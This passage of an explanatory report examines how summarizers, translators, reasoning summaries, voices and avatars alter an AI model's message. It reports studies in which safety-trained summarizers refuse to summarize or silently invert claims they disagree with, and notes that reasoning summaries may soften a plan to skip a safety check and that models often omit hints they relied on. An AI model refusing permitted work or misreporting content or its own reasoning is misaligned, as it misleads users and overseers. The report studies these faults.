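About 77% of the scenarios ended in a claim that the text did not support, and about 67% of those claims followed the stereotype. This means that about 52% of all the scenarios, or roughly 36,000, ended in an unsupported stereotyped claim, and another 25% or so ended in an unsupported claim that went against the stereotype. If a model picked at random between two candidates, half its choices would follow the stereotype, so the bias is the difference between 50% and 67%. A developer who corrected only the bias would have a summarizer that still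 assigned people roles without evidence, but did so at random.

In 900 other ambiguous scenarios about social biases beyond gender and profession, Apple's model invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of these inventions followed stereotypes. Google's Gemma3-1B, which has about a third as many parameters, invented one in 6% of cases, so the small size of Apple's model doesn't fully explain its rate.

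AI Forensics also tested what the model chose to keep. In summaries of 200 generated news stories, it mentioned the main character's ethnicity at different rates:

| Ethnicity of the main character | Summaries that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| White | 53% |
| Black | 64% |
| Hispanic or Asian | Over 80% |

Every one of these summaries could be accurate, so checking them one by one against their sources would not reveal the problem. Only someone who reads many such notifications will see ethnicity treated as newsworthy more often for some groups than for others. If the researchers divided the stories evenly, with 50 per group, chance could explain the gap between 53% and 64%, but probably not the gap between 53% and over 80%.

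AI Forensics wrote its scenarios to be ambiguous, and most real notifications aren't. The 77% rate therefore applies only to ambiguous texts and doesn't predict how many of a day's notification summaries will be wrong.

### When the summary replaces the memory

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether a bad summary can mislead people who already know the facts because they saw the event themselves.

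SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) first tested how well AI systems summarize video. It used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The main difference is that one clip shows a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized each clip five times, with a prompt that asked for at least 300 factual, neutral words. Of the 20 summaries, 19 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of the summaries added material that wasn't in the clip. The test used one prompt and two nearly identical videos, so these percentages don't give a general error rate. The omissions are still striking, because the models had ample room to mention the collision.

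In the experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips and read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later. The summary named either the right road sign or the wrong one. The participants then took a 12-question test with two options per question.

Among participants who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one, which is slightly worse than guessing. Participants hadn't forgotten the video in general, since 96.6% correctly remembered whether it was day or night.

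According to SmarterArticles, the researchers introduced the errors in this part of the study by editing the AI-generated text to swap the signs, so that the two groups' summaries would differ in a controlled way. The experiment therefore shows how a plausible false detail affects readers, but doesn't measure how often a summarizer produces one. A summary that omits the collision might have less effect, because anyone who watched the clip would probably notice the omission.

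The 39-point gap may also combine the inaccurate summary misleading people with the accurate one helping them, since the accurate summary named the right sign shortly before the test and may have reminded people who would otherwise have forgotten it. A two-option test can't fully separate people whose memory changed from people who had no memory of the sign and trusted the text. For a product this distinction may not matter much, because both groups end up believing the summary.

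Some participants learned that an AI had written their summary, and others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), this made no difference to how often they accepted the false detail, and neither did their trust in AI or familiarity with it. This suggests that Apple's italics, which indicate only that software wrote the summary, may not stop people from believing its errors. A warning to check the original might work better, since iPhone users can open the notification, while participants couldn't watch the clip again.

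People may also fail to notice how much a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants had both user reviews and an AI summary, and most said they trusted the reviews more. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it so, and it often swayed people who had marked it as unhelpful. Making users more skeptical may therefore achieve little, because these users were already skeptical.

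A summary can change a decision without containing a false detail. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports an experiment in which people read either positive product reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 52.3% of cases after reading the reviews and 83.7% after reading the summaries. One plausible reason is that the summaries left out the small complaints that even happy customers tend to include.

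### Translation

A machine translation module also rewrites the core model's text, and it makes some of the same decisions even without a length limit. Turkish uses one pronoun, *o*, for both "he" and "she". A module that translates a Turkish answer about a doctor into English has to choose "he" or "she", write "they" or repeat the noun. Choosing a gender can introduce the kind of stereotype that AI Forensics found in summaries.

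Translation can also attach an event to the wrong person. In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, then chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada to mourn the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta automatically translated it into English as an announcement that Siddaramaiah himself had died. He complained publicly, and Meta apologized and said it had fixed the problem. As with the BBC's headlines, the false statement appeared under the original writer's name. People who relied on the translation generally couldn't check it against the Kannada.

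## Safety-trained summarizers that alter their source

A summarizer can reverse its source's meaning because its training has led it to treat a claim as false or harmful, even when the source is clear and the summary has enough room to state the claim accurately. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) call this *alignment-induced unfaithfulness* in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. It changes or removes something in the source, rather than adding an invented detail.

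### Two versions of one document

To isolate the effect, Zahraei and colleagues built 940 pairs of documents. The documents average 264 words, and each presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The two documents in a pair share a template and differ only in the claim. The *confirming* version makes a claim that language models accept, such as that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death. The *opposing* version makes a claim that models reject, in this case that infants should sleep on their stomachs.

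Of the pairs, 386 cover safety topics such as health misinformation and ethnic stereotypes, and 248 cover facts and mathematics. The other 306 cover contested questions, such as immigration policy, where there is less reason to expect a model to favor either version.

The researchers asked 22 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models at particular points in their training, to summarize every document in one sentence. For each checkpoint they calculated the *FaithGap*, the difference between the percentages of confirming and opposing documents that it summarized faithfully:

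$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate}_{\text{confirming}} - \text{FaithRate}_{\text{opposing}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized 99.0% of the confirming documents faithfully and 66.7% of the opposing ones, so its FaithGap, the difference between the two, is 32.3 percentage points. That was the largest gap with the direct prompt, which asked only for a summary. The smallest was 3.8 points, for a version of the open model Tulu 3 without safety training.

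Every checkpoint summarized at least 94% of the confirming documents faithfully, so a general inability to summarize can't explain the gaps. On contested questions, the gap stayed within four points of zero. The problem seems to arise only on questions where a model strongly favors one answer.

That belief does not have to be about safety. Across the 22 checkpoints, the gap averaged 30.7 points on safety topics and 16.8 points on facts and mathematics, where models corrected wrong integrals without saying so. Larger models tended to have larger gaps. Llama 3.1 had a gap of 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion, so the small summarizers that run on phones may be less prone to altering their source than the large models that run in data centers.

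### From an open disclaimer to a silent inversion

Zahraei and colleagues sorted the summaries into eight types. The examples below are illustrations, based on a document reporting a study that concludes infants should sleep on their stomachs.

| Type of summary | Illustration | Counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | A large study found that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Yes |
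| Report with a separate disclaimer | The same sentence, then "[Note: this contradicts medical advice.]" | Yes |
| Hedging | A study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | No |
| Editorial label | A study falsely concluded that infants should sleep on their stomachs. | No |
| Appended correction | A study found stomach sleeping safest. However, infants should sleep on their backs. | No |
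| Reframing | This is a fictional study of infant sleep. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. | No |
| Silent inversion | A large study found that infants should sleep on their backs. | No |

Silent inversion is the most serious type, because readers come away believing the opposite of what the document claims and have no reason to check, whereas a refusal is obvious. This difference affects how to interpret the headline figure, because refusals make up more than half of Claude Sonnet's failures on opposing documents. On safety topics it refused 46.6% of the time and silently inverted the claim only 1.3% of the time. GPT-4o had a smaller overall gap, 20.5 points, but silently inverted 14.5% of the opposing claims on safety topics. A company that chose its summarizer by FaithGap alone would pick GPT-4o, although it is more likely to mislead users without their noticing.

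Some of the scoring rules are debatable. They count a disclaimer in brackets as faithful but not a correction after "however", though both tell the reader what the document claims and that the summarizer disputes it. They also treat "according to the document" as hedging, which many people would consider a fair way to report a study.

A language model, Qwen 2.5, assigned all these labels. As a check, five people labeled 100 of the summaries, and their majority verdict on whether a summary was faithful matched Qwen's every time. However, one model wrote all 100 of those summaries, and Qwen labeled tens of thousands.

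### What preference training does

After training a language model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it to answer questions in several stages. The model first learns to imitate good example answers. In *preference training*, it then learns from pairs of answers, adjusting toward the one marked as better in each pair. Some developers add a last stage that rewards the model for correct solutions to problems a computer can check. Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 are useful here because their developers published a checkpoint from each stage.

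| Model | FaithGap after imitation | After preference training | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during preference training in all four models. The larger Tulu model changed most on safety topics. Its share of faithful summaries of opposing documents fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Most of the summaries that stopped being faithful became inversions. Zahraei and colleagues write that preference training removes the hedges and disclaimers that would have made such changes visible. This model doesn't quite fit that description, since its hedging rose slightly, from 2.3% to 4.9%, and it had no disclaimers to remove.

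Safety training is only part of the cause. The researchers trained their own versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the examples that a classifier had flagged as safety-related. After preference training, the gap on safety topics was 40.4 points with those examples and 32.9 without them. This suggests that safety data contributes to the gap, but four-fifths of it remained without the flagged examples. The classifier may have missed some examples, or ordinary training to give correct answers may also teach a model to correct its sources. A summarizer may therefore have the problem even if nobody trained it to refuse harmful requests.

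The documents are also artificial, and they state false claims with unusual authority. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, silent inversions almost vanished, appearing in two of 4,592 responses. With the direct prompt, the models still summarized 37–46% of the posts unfaithfully, mostly by hedging. The researchers treat these rates as a lower bound. That seems too strong, because the study included no accurate posts for comparison, and a model might write "the user claims" even about a post it agrees with. Inversion rates near 47% are therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but softened claims may be common.

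### Should a summarizer repeat a dangerous falsehood?

A parent who reads that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs might act on it. On this view, a summarizer should correct the claim, and the FaithGap measures good behavior.

Zahraei and colleagues reply that reporting a document is a different task from giving advice. If someone asks whether to drink bleach, the model should advise against it. If someone asks what a document claims, the model can report the claim and add a separate disclaimer, which the researchers count as faithful. The parent then gets the warning and learns that the document is unreliable. If the model silently reverses the claim, the parent gets correct advice about sleep, but the dangerous document looks sound, so the parent may trust the rest of it or pass it on.

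This is persuasive as long as there is room for the disclaimer. On the watch, which has space for 40 characters, "Study: infants safest on stomachs" leaves only seven. It may be best there to show no summary and ask the person to open the full message, but the study would probably count that as a refusal, and therefore a failure.

### A module that passes its own tests

Suppose someone photographs a leaflet and asks an assistant what the leaflet says about a vaccine. The core model writes, "The leaflet claims that the vaccine permanently alters your DNA, which is false." A summarizer then shortens this to fit a watch screen: "Leaflet: vaccine doesn't alter DNA." A test that screens the summarizer's output for misinformation would pass this text, because its statement about the vaccine is true. Standard faithfulness tests would probably miss the error too because, as Zahraei and colleagues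 note, these tests use harmless sources, which contain nothing that safety training would lead a model to change. The summarizer can therefore pass its safety tests while misreporting the core model's message, and the person ends up trusting the leaflet.

The core model's own statements are more often true than the claims in these experiments, so a summarizer has less reason to change them. It might still do so if its information is older than the core model's, for instance about a recommended dose that has since changed. The study didn't test that situation, but one result makes it plausible. When Claude Sonnet had to reason step by step before summarizing, it faithfully summarized only 42.4% of the *confirming* documents, which made accurate claims, and recast 30.9% of them as fictional, satirical or hypothetical.

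Among other models, step-by-step reasoning raised the gap for the larger Llama 3.1 from 26.1 to 40.7 points but lowered it for the larger Tulu 3 from 31.4 to 26.5.

An instruction to report only what the document states, without adding opinions, helped more often. It raised GPT-4o's faithfulness on opposing documents from 78.6% to 96.1%, though some silent inversions remained. Four of the 15 models did worse with the instruction, much as a request for accuracy backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiments. Gemma 3 12B fell from 86.7% to 80.1%, largely because the ban on opinions also stopped it from adding disclaimers. Allowing a clearly separate note might avoid this.

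Zahraei and colleagues also repeated the preference training of one Tulu model, this time marking faithful summaries as the better answers. This reduced the model's gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not measure whether the retrained model became less safe in other ways, so a company would need to check that before using the method.

### Who writes the "thinking" that users see

Many language models now work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI and Anthropic show users a summary of this text, which makes the summarizer another rendering module. A user who opens a panel labeled "thinking" may expect the original text instead.

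Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* says that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the original reasoning. The model that did the reasoning doesn't receive the summary and so can't correct it. On recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, developers get no reasoning text unless they request the summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which a "summarizer" produces the text and developers have to request it.

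In an example from OpenAI, the question is "What is the capital of France?" The summary, written in the first person, describes thinking about adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is only "The capital of France is Paris." The first person makes the summary sound like the model's own thoughts, although it is a condensed version of them.

These arrangements change over time. In mid-2025, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, while the newer Claude 4 models returned summaries. AWS's *Extended thinking* warns developers using Claude through Amazon that the summarizer's prompt may change. The same reasoning could therefore produce a different summary later, even if the developer changes nothing.

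Some Claude models also write short progress updates during long tasks. Unlike the reasoning, these updates are meant for the person watching, but the product again receives a summary, normally a sentence or two long. When the developer sends the update back as part of the conversation, the model receives its full original note. The user and the model then have different versions of the same message, so if the user asks about a detail in the short version, the model may answer based on the long one.

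### Could a summary make reasoning look better than it was?

A model's reasoning can include things that would worry a user, such as a plan to skip a safety check or an admission that the answer is a guess. If a safety-trained summarizer treats such passages as it treats false claims in documents, it might soften or drop them. This is an inference from Zahraei and colleagues' results, which cover summaries of documents, not of reasoning. Judging by the results for Reddit posts, which are informal and tentative like reasoning, softening would be more likely than inversion.

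There are reasons to doubt the inference. A provider can train a summarizer specifically for this task, and Anthropic states in its guide that its summaries preserve the key ideas, though it gives no measurements. Anthropic can also openly withhold reasoning for safety reasons by replacing the passage with an encrypted block. Developers can recognize the block and know that something is missing, whereas a softened sentence would give them no such sign.

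Even an accurate summary can mislead if the reasoning is incomplete. In 2025 Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and examined cases where the models used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, a faithful summary would leave out the hint too. Both models are old now, and the questions were multiple-choice and fairly easy, so current rates could be quite different.

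### Do reasoning summaries create false trust?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such summaries help people spot wrong answers. They recruited 25 high-school graduates for each of five conditions and showed each person an AI's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

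One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the full reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a summary of it by GPT-4o mini, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. *False trust* is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

$$\text{False trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers judged correct}}{\text{all answers judged correct}}$$

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
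|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning summaries can create false trust and that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their results, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation, and people who read a summary accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The differences are also small. Each false-trust figure is based on roughly 110 to 130 accepted answers, so chance could easily explain a gap of four points.

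The effect of summaries seemed to depend on what participants knew. Participants who said they knew the answer immediately had a false-trust rate of 21.4% with a summary, the lowest of any condition. Among those who thought they might solve the problem with more time, the rate was 44.9% with a summary and 35.7% with arguments on both sides. Like this second group, an assistant's users often know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to check it.

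The clearest pattern was that people accepted the AI's answer far more often when they rated the summary helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it (77.3% of the time) than when they rated the summary unhelpful (25.0%). Their judgments were about equally accurate in both cases (57.0% and 58.3%). Some people may have rated a summary helpful because they already believed the answer, so the rating may not have caused the acceptance. Still, a company that tunes its reasoning summaries to win high ratings could make its answers more believable without making users better at spotting wrong ones.

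## Passing the model's intent to the modules

A text-to-speech module usually receives the core model's sentence without the conversation that led to it. If a person asks whether to stop their medication tonight or wait to see the doctor, and the model answers "I don't think you should stop the medication today", the stress belongs on "today". Developers can pass that information to a voice or an avatar in several ways.

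### Markup for stress, pauses and pronunciation

One way is to put instructions inside the text. Baggia, Bagshaw and colleagues (2010), in *Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML) Version 1.1*, define a standard set of tags that a TTS engine processes but does not read aloud. Here is the answer in SSML, with a dose added and the opening tag's technical details left out:

```xml
<speak>
  I don't think you should stop the medication
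  <emphasis level="strong">today</emphasis>.
  <break time="400ms"/>
  Keep taking <sub alias="two milligrams">2 mg</sub>.
</speak>
```

The first tag inside the text specifies strong stress on "today", and the second specifies a 0.4-second pause. The third replaces "2 mg" with words, so the engine doesn't have to infer the unit. Another tag, `phoneme`, gives an exact pronunciation and could specify whether "read" rhymes with "red".

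The core model or a script chooses which word to stress, but the engine decides how to stress it, and sometimes whether to. The standard treats most values as indications, and it lets an engine ignore a prosody tag that it judges redundant or improper. Amazon's *Supported SSML tags* and Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* show how much of the standard two commercial products support:

| Purpose of the tag | Amazon Polly, neural voices | Google Chirp 3 HD voices |
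|---|---|---|
| Stress a word | No | No |
| Add a pause | Yes | Yes |
| Replace the written form | Yes | Yes |
| Give a pronunciation | Yes | Yes |
| Set pitch, speed and volume | Partly | Yes |

With either product, a developer can control how the voice reads a dose but can't use the standard tag to stress "today". Amazon's neural voices return an error if the text contains that tag, so the developer knows it failed. Google's voices ignore it, so a log could show a request for stress that the voice never applied. Google also doesn't accept SSML in streaming requests, which send text in pieces and are often used by fast voice assistants.

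Even voices that accept stress markup carried it out only about half the time in *Knowing What to Stress*.

Language models can also write poor markup. When Ould Ouali, Sani and colleagues prompted seven open models to annotate 100 French passages, the models left out many of the pauses and prosody settings (*Improving French Synthetic Speech Quality via SSML Prosody Control*, 2025). The researchers then trained two small models, one to place pauses and one to set the numerical values, which cut the errors in pitch, speed and volume by 25–40%. In a listening test, 18 people rated the naturalness of marked-up speech 3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the same voice without markup. The test didn't measure what they understood. The markup also seems to have been copied from human recordings of the passages, so the result shows what good markup can achieve but not how well the trained models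 write it.

Software can easily check markup before the speech is played, by rejecting invalid tags and confirming that removing all the tags leaves the core model's exact words. But the log records only what the developer asked for, so the audio needs a separate check.

### Delivery cues written with the answer

The core model can also describe the delivery in looser terms. *Monadic Chat*, a chat application, has its language model generate the reply and its delivery cues together, then passes both to the TTS engine. Some engines take cues inside the text, while OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts takes them in a separate field. The medication answer might look like this in the two formats:

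```text
Cues in the text
  [breathe] I don't think you should stop the medication *today*.

Cues in a separate field
  Text:          I don't think you should stop the medication today.
  Instructions:  Calm and sure, at an even pace. Stress "today", because
                 the listener asked whether to stop tonight or wait.
```

Here the core model chooses the cue based on the conversation, but the result also depends on the voice. According to Monadic Chat, OpenAI's more neutral voices respond less to instructions than its expressive ones, so a company that changes the voice may also change how sure the assistant sounds.

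The first format follows Inworld, a speech company that gives developers prompts for their language models. Its voices stress a word between single asterisks but read double asterisks aloud. Language models often use double asterisks for bold text, so if one does this by mistake in medical advice, the voice can say the word "asterisk". Other vendors use different tags, so a cue that works with one voice may do nothing with another.

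Prompts about delivery can change the words too. Inworld asks for answers of one or two sentences in one prompt, which could lead the core model to drop the exception about a rash. Another prompt includes a request for fillers such as "um", which make a speaker sound less certain, although Inworld advises against them in customer support and other formal uses. Google Cloud rewrites a hotel's cancellation policy in its advice on natural-sounding scripts. In the original, failure to give notice "will result in a charge". The new version introduces the policy as "just a heads-up" and ends the request for notice with "okay?" Google Cloud says this softens the tone, but it might also lead a guest to take the charge less seriously.

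Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Mean?*, tested whether listeners hear the intended effect of such instructions. They told five TTS systems to stress a particular word, then asked native English speakers to pick the most prominent word in each recording. With the best system, gpt-4o-mini-tts, listeners picked the requested word 26.5% of the time, compared with about 14% expected from guessing. The other four scored between 4% and 15%.

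Listeners are unreliable judges of stress, so even a perfect voice would not have scored 100%. On check recordings in which the stressed word was already known, the same listeners chose it only 41% of the time. The score for gpt-4o-mini-tts was a little under halfway between chance and that 41%.

It did much better with broad instructions. Adding "slightly", "very" or "extremely" changed its loudness, pitch and speed in the right order, and listeners heard the intended differences in the strength of an emotion. In the medication example, the speech would therefore probably sound calm and sure, but it might not stress "today" as instructed.

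A developer can log these cues and screen them for obvious mistakes, such as a laugh during a diagnosis. Free-form instructions are harder to check than tags, because an instruction like "calm and sure" has no exact acoustic definition.

### Describing the purpose of a movement

Animated characters need instructions for their bodies as well. *Towards a Common Framework for Multimodal Generation* (Kopp, Krenn et al., 2006) proposed SAIBA (Situation, Agent, Intention, Behavior, Animation), which divides the work into three stages. The software plans what to communicate, selects speech and movements that communicate it, and then performs them. The first stage passes its plan to the second in Function Markup Language (FML), which describes the purpose without referring to the body. The second stage passes its selections to the third in Behavior Markup Language (BML).

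For the medication answer, the FML could record that the speaker advises against stopping, is fairly sure, and is contrasting today with a later date. The second stage might then choose a headshake and write BML that times it to the word "don't". The core model would be responsible for the purpose, and the people who built the character's library would be responsible for how the character expresses it. In *GRETA*, a platform built on SAIBA, such a library could pair anger with a frown and broad arm gestures (Grimaldi, Galland and colleagues, 2025).

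Because this arrangement leaves a detailed record, a developer who sees the avatar shrug can check whether the FML described the speaker as unsure or the second stage picked an unsuitable movement. The *BML 1.0 Standard* also requires a warning when the animation software drops a movement. If a developer has marked a movement as required and the software can't perform it, the software abandons the whole block, including any speech. That would suit a signing avatar whose headshake means "not", since showing nothing is safer than showing the opposite of what was meant. BML can also contain SSML for speech, but software that can't interpret the SSML falls back to the plain text, and the standard's rules for that case don't mention a warning.

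BML, which describes movements, has a published standard. Researchers found it harder to agree on FML, which describes communicative purposes. *Representing Communicative Functions in SAIBA with a Unified Function Markup Language* lists unresolved problems with FML and proposes a single version to address many of them.

The core model also may not specify an intent, even when a format for one exists. GRETA's module for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, puts the finished answer in an FML file, and other modules can then infer functions such as negation from the text. In the gesture system by Ghanad Torshizi and colleagues, GPT-4 chooses a gesture directly and software converts the choice into BML, so a log of that BML would record the character's behavior but not the reason for it.

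### Giving the module the conversation

Another option is to send the module the conversation and let it infer the intent. This didn't clearly help the text-to-speech systems in *Knowing What to Stress*, but it made a large difference to gesture. Claude chose a mismatch between body and words in 16 of 18 scenarios when it had the dialogue and the situation, compared with four when it had only the line.

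Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella conclude that developers don't need a separate process to decide when the body should depart from the words. Part of their evidence is that naming the type of mismatch, which raised the count from 16 to 18, made no statistically significant difference. But that test could not have found one. It uses only the scenarios in which the two conditions disagree, and there were two of those. Even with both pointing the same way, the *p*-value is

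$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 0.5$$

Both scenarios involved criticism that a warm expression should soften. Telling someone not to stop their medication is a similar task, so stating the intent explicitly may still help.

Explicit instructions and full context seem to have opposite weaknesses. A speech module often fails to stress a word when instructed to, while a gesture module with the full context can infer what a speaker means but can also contradict the words. However, the experiments tested different steps. In the stress experiments, the system received the right word to stress and had to produce the sound. In the gesture experiment, Claude had to choose the movements, and the researchers adjusted their strength and timing by hand before viewers saw them.

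A product needs both steps to work. Claude Haiku picked the right word to stress 88% of the time, and the better voices stressed a marked word about 52% of the time. If those errors are independent, combining the two would deliver the intended stress in roughly

$$0.88 \times 0.52 \approx 0.46$$

of cases, plus a few in which the voice stressed the right word by accident. Better inference alone can't raise that above 52% or so.

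For gesture, the greater risk is a wrong inference. A module that can detect that "It was a complete disaster" is a joke might also wrongly interpret "I don't think" as reluctance and give the avatar a doubtful look. The core model could limit the module's inferences by sending a short statement with the conversation, such as "sincere, fairly sure, no irony". In the experiment, Claude's output included a field for whether the behavior it chose matched the words, and a medical product could hold back any answer marked as a mismatch. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella did not test such limits, and the field's reliability depends on the model that fills it in.

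The rest of Claude's output would be harder to check automatically because its 393 descriptions of tone used 151 different phrases, most of them only once. Sending the conversation also gives a person's medical details to another module, which may belong to another company.

### One model for words and voice

With a speech-native model, nothing has to pass between modules. *ProsodyLM* gives the example of asking an assistant to repeat a weather forecast. A person would say it more slowly and clearly the second time, but a TTS module that receives the same sentence twice may read it the same way twice. A speech-native model can use the request and its own first attempt. Monadic Chat's documentation says that these models respond faster and take turns more naturally, but that an application can't easily change their delivery.

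The model still has to stress some word in the medication answer, and it can still stress the wrong one. In a chain, a developer who hears the answer read in a doubtful tone can check the text and cues to see whether the core model specified that tone. A speech-native model may come with a transcript, but it contains only the words, so there is no separate record of the intended delivery to compare with the audio. The substitution test is also harder to run, because it needs two readings of the same text, and a new attempt may change the words. If the voice model delegates its reasoning to a separate backend, as OpenAI's GPT-Live does, there is again a handover between models.

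A single model doesn't always infer the right delivery either. *ProsodyLM* had several systems read lines that a script described as spoken "in a high voice" or "in a low voice". GPT-4o, which can generate speech directly, changed its pitch far more than any other system. When the script only implied the style, GPT-4o's pitch difference shrank by almost three-quarters and was only slightly larger than the other systems'. GPT-4o is an old model now, so newer systems may do better, and average pitch is a crude measure of delivery.

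Some speech systems include a readable plan for how the words should sound. ProsodyLM's model writes the text of a sentence and then five values for each word: length, loudness, and the middle, range and slope of its pitch. A separate decoder turns these into sound. A developer could see from the plan that "today" is unusually long and high in pitch. In *BatonVoice* (2025), a language model writes a similar plan for a synthesizer, but each set of values covers about a second or more of speech, so a short word like "today" would usually share its values with its neighbors. A developer can compare either plan with the audio, but can't tell from the values why the model chose them.

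Without such a plan, a developer can have another model listen to the audio and describe it. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) includes captions about pauses and stress. One example mentions "deliberate pauses that emphasize key phrases" but doesn't identify the phrases. The instruction for these captions also tells the model to analyze the transcription, so a caption could partly describe how the words ought to sound instead of how they were spoken. To check the medication answer, a developer would need a caption that names the stressed word from the audio alone.

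## Testing the whole pipeline

A company can test its summarizer, voice and avatar separately, find that each does well, and still ship a product that misleads people. Suppose the core model's answer contains a caveat, such as the exception for people with a rash, and each of three modules preserves it 95% of the time. If the modules fail independently, the caveat reaches the person in

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.857$$

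of cases, or about 86%. One person in seven misses it, although no single module loses it more than one time in twenty.

Failures are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same wording can be hard for every module. Suppose nine messages in ten state their caveat plainly, and all three modules always preserve it. The tenth hedges in an unusual way, such as "I have a hunch", and each module preserves that half the time. Each module still scores 95% overall, and the pipeline now does better than before:

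$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5^3 \approx 0.91$$

But among the unusual messages, only one caveat in eight survives. A tester who reports only the average will miss this, so it helps to report results for each type of wording.

The opposite pattern is slightly worse than independence. If no two modules ever fail on the same message, the losses add up to 15% and the caveat survives 85% of the time. For modules with success rates $p_i$, the survival rate *P* must satisfy

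$$1 - \sum_i (1-p_i) \;\leq\; P \;\leq\; \min_i p_i$$

which here means between 85% and 95%.

That range assumes each module scores 95% on the inputs it receives in the finished product, but component tests often use cleaner inputs. If the voice preserves the caveat in 95% of ordinary sentences but only 70% of the summarizer's terse ones, the caveat survives all three modules in 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 63%, of cases. A later module can also undo an earlier loss. For example, a hesitant voice might restore some of the doubt the summarizer removed. Testing the modules separately misses both effects.

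### Is safety a property of the model?

Researchers have had a broader version of this argument about AI safety. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety from the model alone. For instance, a phishing email may be an ordinary email with a link to a malicious website. The model writing it can't see the website, so it could only prevent phishing by refusing to write emails.

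Their disinformation example is closer to a case of added meaning. Someone could ask a truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and then add misleading context separately, so that the finished message would mislead even though every sentence from the model was true.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse. They expect their argument to apply less strongly to accidents, and they exclude people's overreliance on flawed medical advice, where they say it makes sense to study models. A voice that stresses "today" by accident isn't misuse, so their conclusion doesn't automatically cover it. But their premise that a model can't guard against something it has no information about still applies, because in a chain of modules the core model usually has no information about the voice or the face.

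Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider work on models useless, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Much of the disagreement arises because Narayanan and Kapoor ask where people can judge whether an AI is safe, while Cullen asks where to intervene.

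When a module adds meaning, the fault may appear in one place and be easiest to fix in another. Testing the core model's text can't reveal the added meaning, but changing that text may still be the easiest fix. If the core model wrote "Keep taking the medication until you've spoken to your doctor", a voice's delivery would be less likely to imply that stopping tomorrow is fine. Some faults do belong to a single module. A voice that reads the score 96-91 as a range will do so in any product, and a component test can find that quickly.

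Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that the usual tests leave a gap between testing single parts and testing the finished application. Tests of a model, or of one component attached to it, mostly keep everything else constant. Tests of a finished application can show that something went wrong, but often not how the components caused it.

They illustrate the gap with a hypothetical chatbot that offers mental health support to a company's employees. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's classifier labels the situation a crisis, and a language model writes a response to the crisis. The result is a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress. The language model responded sensibly to what it received, so testing it alone would not reveal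 the problem.

Neumann and Singh call this accumulation of effects a *cascade*, in which components can amplify, dampen or cancel one another's effects. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often this happens. They also describe "presentational" changes, giving formatting rules and templates as examples. A voice or a face fits that description too. If they are right, testers need to change two modules at once, in addition to running the substitution test, which changes one module and keeps the rest constant.

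### What a transcript leaves out

Companies often test voice products by grading a transcript of what the product said. This can catch a harmful sentence, but it can't detect how the voice delivered a harmless one. Let *T* be the transcript of a recording and *g* the grade. If two renderings of text *t* keep the same words, and the transcription is accurate, then

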